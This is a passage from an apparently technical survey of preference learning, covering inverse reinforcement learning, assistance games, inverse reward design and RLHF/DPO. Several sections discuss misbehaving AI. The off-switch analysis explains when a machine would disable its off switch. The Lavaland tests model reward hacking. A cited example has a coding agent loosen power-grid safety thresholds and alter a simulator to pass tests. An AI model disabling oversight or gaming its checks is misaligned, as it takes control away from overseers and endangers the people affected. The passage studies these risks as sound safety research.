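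Choosing wrongly can lead to high regret, which is the best achievable value minus the value of the policy followed. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. If M is the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward, then every policy has a regret of at least M/2 under some reward. To prove this, suppose policy b has regret M under R, and let p be any policy the assistant might follow. Under R, p's regret is the best achievable value minus p's value. Under -R, its regret is at least p's value under R minus b's value under R, because b was available. These two regrets add up to at least M, so one of them is at least M/2. In a single choice between two flights with rewards between -1 and 1, M is 2, and an assistant that tosses a coin never has an expected regret above 1. Without assumptions about Ana's planner, no amount of watching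 her lets the assistant guarantee anything better than the coin. However, this is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones that nobody would take seriously.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not remove the degenerate pairs, although it usually works against results of this kind. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure.

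Any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines to the policy, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 for doing this", so its complexity is within a small constant of the simplest possible pair's. A realistic account of Ana has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. If the degenerate pairs need 100 bits beyond the policy and the realistic one needs 1,000, a prior that halves with every bit makes each degenerate pair 2^900 times as probable as the realistic one.

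The researchers assume that a realistic account needs so much extra information, and they label this premise a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgements of rationality depend on many details. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

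A separate result does not depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, define -p as the planner that does with R what p would do with -R. Then (-p, -R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. A simplicity prior therefore gives little basis for deciding whether Ana is pursuing her values competently or pursuing their opposite with perfect incompetence. It could still favor one of the two, since a ten-bit difference in length would make the shorter description about a thousand times more likely. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees that the shorter one is right.

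All of this depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the symbol "0" stands for the true account of Ana, making that account the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which short programs can express the operations in their proof, such as applying a planner to a reward or flipping a sign. That seems fair for ordinary programming languages. Someone might still prefer a language with short expressions for temptation, forgetting and regret, but that choice would in effect build the missing assumptions into the language.

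Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent planner about as simple as before, because it only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but one could build others by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

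### What people assume about one another

People still regularly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they specify what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely. One example, "People are usually fairly good at getting what they want", immediately rules out the anti-greedy account. The result resembles Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

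The researchers illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds two kings and has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds a pair of tens. Bob has been betting as if he does, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think, from the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he does. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, one could look inside to see whether it was estimating its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it doesn't rule this out, but the method works only if the variable called "cards" really represents cards. If Alice were human, one could watch what she does in other situations, but interpreting that behaviour would again require normative assumptions.

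A developer could write such assumptions down or try to learn some of them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because someone could consistently do the opposite of what they want, so the researchers tried two additions. In one version, the system learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in new tasks. In the other, it learned the planner and rewards together but started from the assumption that the person was close to optimal.

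This study simulated people walking on a grid. Some were tempted by nearby rewards, some were over- or underconfident about slipping, and some couldn't look far ahead. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the gain. Better networks may well have reduced the loss since 2019, but learning the planner would still require known rewards or an assumption of near-optimality.

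A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), give an example in which a person stands near a hole with two prizes beyond it, one worth 4 to them and the other 1. If falling in is worth -10 and happens half the time, a rational person walks away whichever prize is larger, which reveals nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist who puts the risk at 10 percent tries for the larger prize, because they expect 2.6 from it and -0.1 from the smaller. An observer who knows about the optimism learns which prize the person prefers, while one who doesn't may conclude that the person doesn't mind falling in.

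Language models offer another possible source of normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues' participants wrote that the walker could not resist the donuts or did not know about the other branch, and novels, advice columns and court reports contain similar explanations. A model trained on human text therefore learns how people explain behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce any sentence just as it can produce any action. Relying on people's explanations means assuming that they are mostly right, which seems reasonable for lunches and flights but is less safe where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a language model may pick up whichever kind of explanation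 is more common in its training text.

It is still unclear how well this works. ChatGPT's higher score for taking personal preferences into account suggests that a language model can make good use of what people reveal. But remembering that Ana likes dawn flights is easier than judging whether booking them is a mistake. With a customer like Biechy and colleagues' forgetful flyer, a language model given only the bookings has to guess from what is common among people. A written complaint might help if the customer knows what went wrong.

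### When a wrong model does no harm

Every simple model of human choice is wrong, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the reward inferred from it becomes useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works this out for the standard models. In its framework, a person with true reward R produces behaviour g(R), but the analyst assumes the behaviour comes from a different rule f. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward R' for which f(R') = g(R). The wrong rule is harmless if R' and R have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, rank all policies in the same order.

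Suppose the analyst assumes Boltzmann-rational choice and calculates each action's value as if the best choices followed it. The inferred reward then has the right optimal policies if and only if the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. Ana meets this condition with 27 percent of her flights going through Madrid, and would do so even if her choices didn't follow a softmax formula. Alice doesn't meet it at the door of the donut shop, because her most likely action there is the wrong one.

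Under the stricter standard, which requires getting the ranking of all policies right, the analyst can be wrong only about beta. The maximum causal entropy model likewise tolerates only a mistake about how much weight the person gives to randomness. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no mistake, even under the looser standard.

None of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. These results count two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they don't measure how large an error a small mistake causes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that the error can be large. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the analyst's discount factor is wrong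 by any amount, the models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. That corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, where 90 degrees would mean that they had nothing in common.

In the airline example, suppose gold status is worth 200 to Ana on every trip, and she earns it for the next trip by putting up with a flight on the big airline. She takes that airline 73 percent of the time, so its net advantage is 1. With her true discount factor of 0.9, gold status on the next trip is worth 180 today, so the discomfort of the flight must be 179. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the status at 182 and concludes that the discomfort is 181. An assistant that combines this figure with her true discount factor gets a net advantage of -1 and books the budget airline. The error of 0.01 reverses the assistant's estimate of her preference because the net advantage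 is a small difference between two large amounts. This is often true of studying for an exam, saving for a pension or having an operation, though of few flights.

Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem, and they can come from a person's false beliefs. For example, drivers plan for the jam they expect, while the analyst uses the actual traffic.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to serious mistakes about preferences. In a choice between two flights, if Ana values the first at 0.01 and the second at 0, she picks the first 50.25 percent of the time when beta is 1. With the values swapped, she picks it 49.75 percent of the time, so opposite preferences change her behaviour by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour can rule out such cases over the full range of rewards. How much this matters depends on why the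 choices are nearly random. If Ana hardly cares which flight she takes, getting her preference wrong loses her only 0.01 in value. But if she cares a great deal and finds the booking page confusing, beta is low and she loses a lot.

These are worst cases, and typical cases may be better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Chan and colleagues' experiments also found large errors from wrong models of bias, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. An analyst can also avoid some of the worst cases by ruling out certain rewards in advance. For example, if Ana gets a reward from only one event, her discount factor does not affect which policies are best, so a mistake about it is harmless. This approach requires the true reward to be among those that remain, which behaviour alone cannot confirm.

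### What uncertain choices reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that a person's uncertainty can make their preferences easier to infer. In one example, an emergency room doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A needless treatment costs c and a missed heart attack costs 1 - c, with the costs scaled to sum to 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 - q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 - c). Treating is therefore at least as good whenever q is at least c.

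The probability at which the doctor starts to treat therefore reveals c. If it is 20 percent, the doctor gives a needless treatment a weight of 0.2 and a missed heart attack a weight of 0.8, and so considers the missed heart attack four times as bad. If the tests were always conclusive, q would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would then treat the sick and send the healthy home whatever the value of c, so no number of decisions would reveal it.

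The most informative patients are those close to the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that log(2/delta)/(D epsilon) decisions are enough to estimate c to within epsilon with probability 1 - delta, where D is the density of patients around the threshold. If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, D is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95 percent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, it takes 1,845. No method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor. The same calculation can show whether a doctor applies different standards to different patients. A threshold of 20 percent for insured patients and 33 percent for uninsured ones would mean that the doctor considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment for insured patients, but only twice as bad for uninsured ones.

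The method also works for some doctors who decide badly. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. If the analyst knows which data the doctor uses, estimating c requires no more decisions than before, provided enough patients are near the threshold those data imply. If the analyst doesn't know, they can still estimate c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/epsilon squared. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the method assumes a lot about the planner, namely that the doctor ignores some evidence but interprets the rest correctly and minimises expected cost.

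The analyst also has to know each patient's actual risk of a heart attack, and the doctor has to judge that risk correctly from the data in use. Suppose a doctor thinks every risk is twice what it is and starts treating when the risk seems to be 20 percent. The actual threshold is then 10 percent, and the analyst would conclude that the doctor considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless treatment, when the doctor considers it only four times as bad.

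## Assistance games and inverse reward design (from 2016)

An analyst who studies a doctor's past decisions can't influence them, but an assistant can ask Ana questions, and she can choose what to show it. In 2016 and 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a theory of preference inference around this kind of interaction. They also dropped the assumption that the objective a person states is the true one. The machine in their models assigns a probability to each objective the person might have and treats whatever the person does, including writing an objective down, as evidence about which one is right.

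Keeping a whole distribution over possible rewards is not always useful. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a machine may as well use the average if it can learn nothing more about the reward. If Ana values a window seat at either 4 or 0, with even odds, and the assistant cannot find out which, it should act as if the seat were worth 2. The distribution is useful when the machine can still learn more, or when it should avoid the worst possibilities rather than do well on average.

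### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player in the model. Their game, now usually called an assistance game, goes like this:

1. Chance picks a starting state s and a parameter theta, which stands for the person's tastes. Both players know the odds, but only the person sees theta.
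2. At each step, both players see the state and each other's past actions, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; theta), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the machine's. The machine does not see this reward.
4. The state changes in a way that depends on both actions, and the next step begins. Gamma discounts later rewards as usual.

If a robot used ordinary IRL to infer the reward function of someone who makes coffee every morning, and then adopted that function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, its reward is higher when the person gets coffee.

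Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Here the only private information is theta, which never changes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision maker. This decision maker is an imaginary coordinator who does not know theta. At every step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule that names an action for each possible theta. The person follows the rule, and the coordinator eliminates every theta for which the rule named a different action. The hidden state is the pair (s, theta), and the machine's best action depends only on the current state and the current belief about theta. The problem is still large, because with three possible values of theta and three possible actions for the person, the coordinator has 27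 rules to choose from at every step.

The person's best policy often differs from what she would do alone. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth theta to her and a staple is worth 1 - theta, with theta between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose theta is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot concludes that theta is below 0.5, estimates it as 0.25, the average of that range, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever theta is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), while the expert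 does so only when theta is exactly 0.5. A system that assumes efficient demonstrations will therefore misinterpret people who are trying to teach it.

The researchers tested this in a simulation. During the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself, using a reward it had inferred by maximum entropy IRL. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to make the features of its route resemble those the robot would expect from someone with the true theta. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching led to significantly lower regret and more accurate inferred rewards. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the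 demonstrator's behaviour. The robot learned nothing from the route if it expected random behaviour, and many different rewards predicted the same route if it expected perfection.

These demonstrators were programs that knew how the robot would interpret them. The POMDP solution also assumes that both players have agreed on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible in reality. Without such an agreement, Ana might click on a flight to show the assistant what she likes, and the assistant might take the click as an order.

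### The off switch

Suppose the assistant is about to buy Ana a non-refundable ticket. As far as it knows, the ticket is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Buying it immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. The assistant can also show Ana the plan and let her stop the purchase. If she knows what the ticket is worth to her and chooses well, she will approve the purchase if the value is +10 and stop it if the value is -10. Deferring to her then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

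Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of the expected loss that the person prevents (4 here) and the expected gain that she lets through (6). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which nature first draws the value of the action, positive with probability p, and only the person sees the result.

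The advantage of deferring comes entirely from what the person knows. If Ana stopped 40 percent of purchases at random, deferring would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 from not deferring. A machine that models presses of its off switch as random therefore has a reason to disable it.

Most people are somewhere in between. If Ana makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the ticket is good or bad, deferring is worth 6(1 - e) - 4e = 6 - 10e, so it beats buying if e is below 0.4. But if the assistant is 95 percent sure that the ticket is good, buying is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 - 10e, so the assistant bypasses her even if she is wrong only 10 percent of the time. In this example, it defers only if she is wrong less often than its own best guess would be.

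For a belief shaped like a bell curve, with mean mu and variance sigma², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that deferring beats the best alternative by

sigma² × (average slope) - |mu| × P(correction).

The slope measures how fast the person's probability of approving rises with the value of the action, and a correction is a decision that overrules the machine's best guess. The machine therefore has more reason to defer when it is uncertain, and less when it has a strong opinion. The researchers think that bypassing the person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the calculation uses the machine's own probabilities, so it gives the same result when the machine's confidence is misplaced. Making the machine as uncertain as possible does not solve this problem. In the researchers' simulations, the machine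 was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the machine aims at what the person values, that asking her has no downside, that there is only one decision to make, and that her response is the machine's only source of information. If the machine had another source, the researchers acknowledge, it might disable the switch, learn about her preferences that way, and then decide for itself.

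*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a stricter standard in an assistance game with shutdown commands. The machine should shut down when the person commands it to, neither prevent nor cause that command, and otherwise do its job well. The command is an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Ana's assistant would not meet this standard, because whether it defers depends on the odds it gives to one particular ticket.

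### A written objective as evidence

Engineers often write a machine's objective themselves and revise it until the machine behaves well in tests. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can fail. Alice is designing a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. At first she penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, the program picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. Because the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight in her tests, she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the program later books one.

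Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating a proxy reward like Alice's as evidence about the true reward, and interpreting it in the light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in that environment, as judged by the true reward:

P(proxy given true reward) is proportional to exp(beta × G).

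Here G is the average true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and beta measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true reward given proxy) is proportional to P(true reward) × exp(beta × G)/Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(beta × G) over all the proxies that the designer could have written.

Suppose an overnight flight is $2 cheaper than a day flight, and a customer either doesn't mind flying overnight or would pay $3 to avoid it. The designer tested the program on this choice and wrote a proxy that books the overnight flight. Compared with the day flight, the overnight flight has a true return of 2 if the customer doesn't mind and -1 if she does. With beta at 1 and only two possible proxies, one for each flight, the likelihood of the designer's proxy is 0.88 if she doesn't mind and 0.27 if she does. Even prior odds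 become a 77 percent probability that she doesn't mind. But if the tests had included no overnight flights, each proxy would do equally well under both hypotheses, so the odds would stay even whatever weight the proxy gave to overnight flights.

Without Z, a hypothesis that gave every flight a high value would always look likely. But Z is hard to compute. Each term requires working out how the machine would behave under a different proxy, there may be infinitely many proxies, and the sum is different for every candidate true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate Z from a sample of proxies or replace it with a sum over trajectories, which turns the problem into maximum entropy IRL. In the second version, the machine works out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment, then infers the reward as if it had watched a person behave that way beta times.

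The machine still has to act on the resulting distribution. With even odds, the overnight flight saves $2 and causes the customer discomfort worth an average of $1.50, so a program that maximises expected reward books it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the machine draw a sample of reward functions from the distribution and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward. Compared with the day flight, the overnight flight's worst case is -1, so the program books the day flight.

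This kind of caution depends on the point of comparison. If the overnight flight counts as zero, the day flight is worth either -2 or 1, so the program books the overnight flight to avoid the worst case of -2. The researchers got the best results by setting the zero point at the average features of the behaviour in training, which favours similar behaviour.

### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava, which the designer had not anticipated. The researchers compared the number of runs in which a robot using their method entered lava with the number for a robot that took the proxy literally.

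In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the proxy's weight for it was arbitrary because lava had never appeared in training. Another version modelled reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way the designer did not intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one registered lava as grass and the other as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

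In the harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at -0.2. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of each of these terrains. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognise them and attached the values to its output. Inverse reward design substantially outperformed the robot that took the reward literally, and the results with the fitted reward followed the same pattern as in the simple versions. Every method had much more difficulty with the classifier, which had to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target and had a good chance of labelling at least one as the target.

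A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to using the method well.

### Asking the designer

Mindermann and colleagues developed a way to ask such questions. The program offers a few reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. For example, it could offer Alice two rewards that both ignore stops, where one selects the $6 flight and the other selects an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $7 nonstop flight to both, but choosing the $8 flight shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. If there are five options, a finished proxy is evidence only about which of the five is best, while questions about worse options can help reveal which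 of the 120 possible rankings is hers.

They tested this on a navigation task and on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each. The program chose the questions it predicted would be most informative. After as few as five questions, offering a few rewards at a time led to lower regret in new environments than offering all of them, even when the questions were chosen at random. Offering more rewards worked better at the very start. The designers were simulated, though, and made errors in exactly the way the program assumed.

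Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) studied real people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Participants could write a separate reward for each training environment instead of looking for one that worked in all of them. The program treated each reward as independent evidence and multiplied the likelihoods. Thirty people tried both methods on five grid maps, and 60 tried them on a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments.

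The researchers showed participants the route to copy, so the study measures how well people can translate a known goal into numbers, which is easier than also deciding on the goal. The advantage also depended on the environments. With five features in total, separate rewards helped when each map contained three or four features, but the two methods did about equally well when each map contained two or all five. The time saved was not significant with three, seven or nine maps.

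### Preferences left in the state of the world

People often don't think to state a preference that the world already satisfies. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, describe a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it and hasn't been told to avoid the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase is still intact. If eight out of ten routes she could have taken would break the vase, the probability of finding it intact is 0.2 if she doesn't care about it and close to 1 if she does. A robot that started with even odds that she cares should now put them at about five to one.

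Their algorithm adds up the probabilities, under a given reward, of every sequence of actions that could have led to the present state. It uses the maximum causal entropy model of behaviour to calculate these probabilities, and adjusts the reward to maximise their total. The researchers compared it with two ways of making a robot avoid side effects, penalising any change and penalising making other states harder to reach.

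All three methods saved the vase, but only the new one could infer tasks. When the robot found two apples in a basket near some apple trees, it began to harvest apples, though its stated reward was zero everywhere. In another test, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and gave it the other battery. The other two methods penalized using a battery as damage, so the train stopped when the stated reward did not include keeping it running.

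The new method failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. No sensible route would have broken it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. Both penalties prevented this. The new method also succeeded when the robot was uncertain about where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase. Ana's calendar could cause the same problem. If it has no meetings before ten, she may be protecting her mornings, or perhaps nobody has asked her for an earlier meeting.

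How long the person has been acting also matters. A vase that has survived 100 steps is stronger evidence that the person wants it intact than one that has survived 10, but someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps probably doesn't want apples much. Shah and colleagues add that the method can miss preferences for good states that human effort did not produce. For example, it would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen is there in spite of what they do.

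The original algorithm needed to know exactly how the environment worked, and the researchers chose its features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models that work backwards from the present. In a physics simulator, the new algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single state of a robot performing it optimally. A real home contains the results of many people's habits and accidents, which are harder to separate.

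### A common formula

Jeon and colleagues treat feedback as a noisy choice among options, and their approach also covers proxy rewards and the state of the world. When an option could correspond to several courses of events, its value is the average of their true returns.

| What the person does | Alternatives | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the machine off | Letting it run | Off: its course so far, then standing still. On: its planned course |
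| Writes a proxy reward | Any other proxy | What the machine would do with that proxy in the training environment |
| Gives an instruction | Other instructions | Any course that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Punishes the machine | Rewarding it | Punishment: what the person expected. Reward: what the machine did |
| Leaves the world in some state | Other states | Any past that would have led to that state, all equally likely |

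What an instruction means can depend on what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also evidence of what they want. If Ana switches the assistant off when she could have corrected it, she probably thought that a correction could not fix its plan. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback at first, and comparisons became more informative once the machine had a rough estimate of the reward.

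The machine combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. This is correct if each piece depends only on the reward and on errors unrelated to those in the other pieces. But if Ana wrongly believes there is a rail strike, her instruction, her click and her correction may all reflect that belief. Three pieces of evidence that each favour "she dislikes trains" by 3 to 1 would then combine to 27 to 1, although all three come from one mistake.

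### When the true objective is missing

These methods can assign probability only to objectives that someone has included among the possibilities. In one experiment by Mindermann and colleagues, the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the program assumed that each feature counted separately. The program became confident and still had high regret in new environments. This is a serious problem for the off-switch argument, because a machine confident in the wrong objective no longer has a reason to defer. Better questions don't always help either, because if a feature never appears in the training environment, the designer's answers there contain no information about its weight.

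The model of the designer can also be wrong. Inverse reward design assumes that designers make random errors, with serious errors less common. Designers who consistently underestimate some drawback don't fit this model, just as people who plan badly don't fit the standard models of choice. The machine may also be wrong about how the designer tested it. If the flight program wrongly assumes that its tests included the overnight flight, it estimates a 77 percent chance that the customer doesn't mind flying overnight, when the estimate should have stayed at 50 percent. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

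Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to provide to make a fixed proxy safe. In their model, a highly capable agent maximises a proxy that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent achieved them. In one example, a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid has to reduce outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many others to list.

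They prove that an average performance of at least V requires

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × [V log(V/v) + (1 - V) log((1 - V)/(1 - v))],

with logarithms to base 2. Here v is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective, and p is the highest probability with which it could bring about any one outcome, averaged over environments. The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to specify many alternatives.

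How alarming this is depends on the values of V, v and p. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that identifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes, which requires safe outcomes to be extraordinarily rare. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension allows outcomes within known groups to share a value, but still assumes that one group gives no information about another. Reward models that generalise well from examples might need much less information.

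They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information can be useful if the agent optimises weakly enough. For any number of bits, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than a policy chosen without any information. But such limits also reduce what a capable agent can achieve.

A machine that infers a distribution over rewards can also end up with a fixed objective. In the paperclip example, the robot stops learning after the demonstration and then maximises the average reward under its belief. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep learning about preferences as they act, by asking questions and receiving feedback, much as in an assistance game in which the person stays involved to the end. They do not determine under what conditions this would prevent a catastrophe.

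## Learning from comparisons, and what they hide about the people who compare (from 2017)

Few people can write a reward function, but most can pick the better of two answers. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method in which people repeatedly watch two examples of a program's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

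1. Engineers train a language model to imitate answers that people have written. The result is the reference policy.
2. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources, and the rater prefers it.
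3. The engineers replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for a prompt x and an answer y. They train this reward model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible, assuming Boltzmann-rational choice with beta at 1. For comparisons, the usual name for this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is tau times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, which measures how far the policy pi has moved from the reference policy pi_ref. Without it, the policy could drift towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model.

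Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. It uses a formula that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give for the policy that maximises the objective in step 4:

pi(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/tau)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = tau log(pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)) + tau log Z(x).

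The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are subtracted. Engineers can therefore put the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy itself to make the raters' choices likely. Suppose tau is 1 and training has tripled the policy's probability of giving one answer and halved that of the other. The implied difference in reward is log 6, so the policy predicts that raters prefer the first answer six times out of seven. DPO simplifies the training but uses the same comparisons.

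### What comparisons settle for a single rater

Under ideal conditions, comparisons reveal more than a record of someone's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that they determine the return of every trajectory up to one constant. If p is the probability that a rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the formula for Boltzmann-rational choice gives

log(p/(1 - p)) = beta(G(A) - G(B)), so G(A) = G(B) + (1/beta) log(p/(1 - p)).

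If we hold B fixed and let A be each of the other trajectories in turn, we learn every return up to an additive constant, G(B). Adding the same constant to every return never changes which policy is best.

Comparing parts of trajectories reveals even more. If Ana could compare an early alarm with nothing happening, her answers would determine the reward for the alarm alone. That would rule out the model in which she enjoys early alarms, even though it fitted her bookings perfectly.

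The result depends on noise in the rater's choices, because comparisons reveal the size of a preference only through how often the rater chooses against it. If Ana always picked the trip she preferred, her comparisons would reveal only how she ranked the trips. An assistant might know that she preferred the direct flight to the Madrid flight, and preferred both to staying at home, but it could not tell whether she would accept a 20 percent risk of cancellation to fly direct.

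The proof also assumes that raters compare every pair often enough to reveal p exactly, that their noise has the Boltzmann form with a known beta, and that they see everything that happened. Finally, it assumes that the same return function underlies every choice, which may not hold for one person on different days and usually fails when several people rate.

### The same votes from different populations

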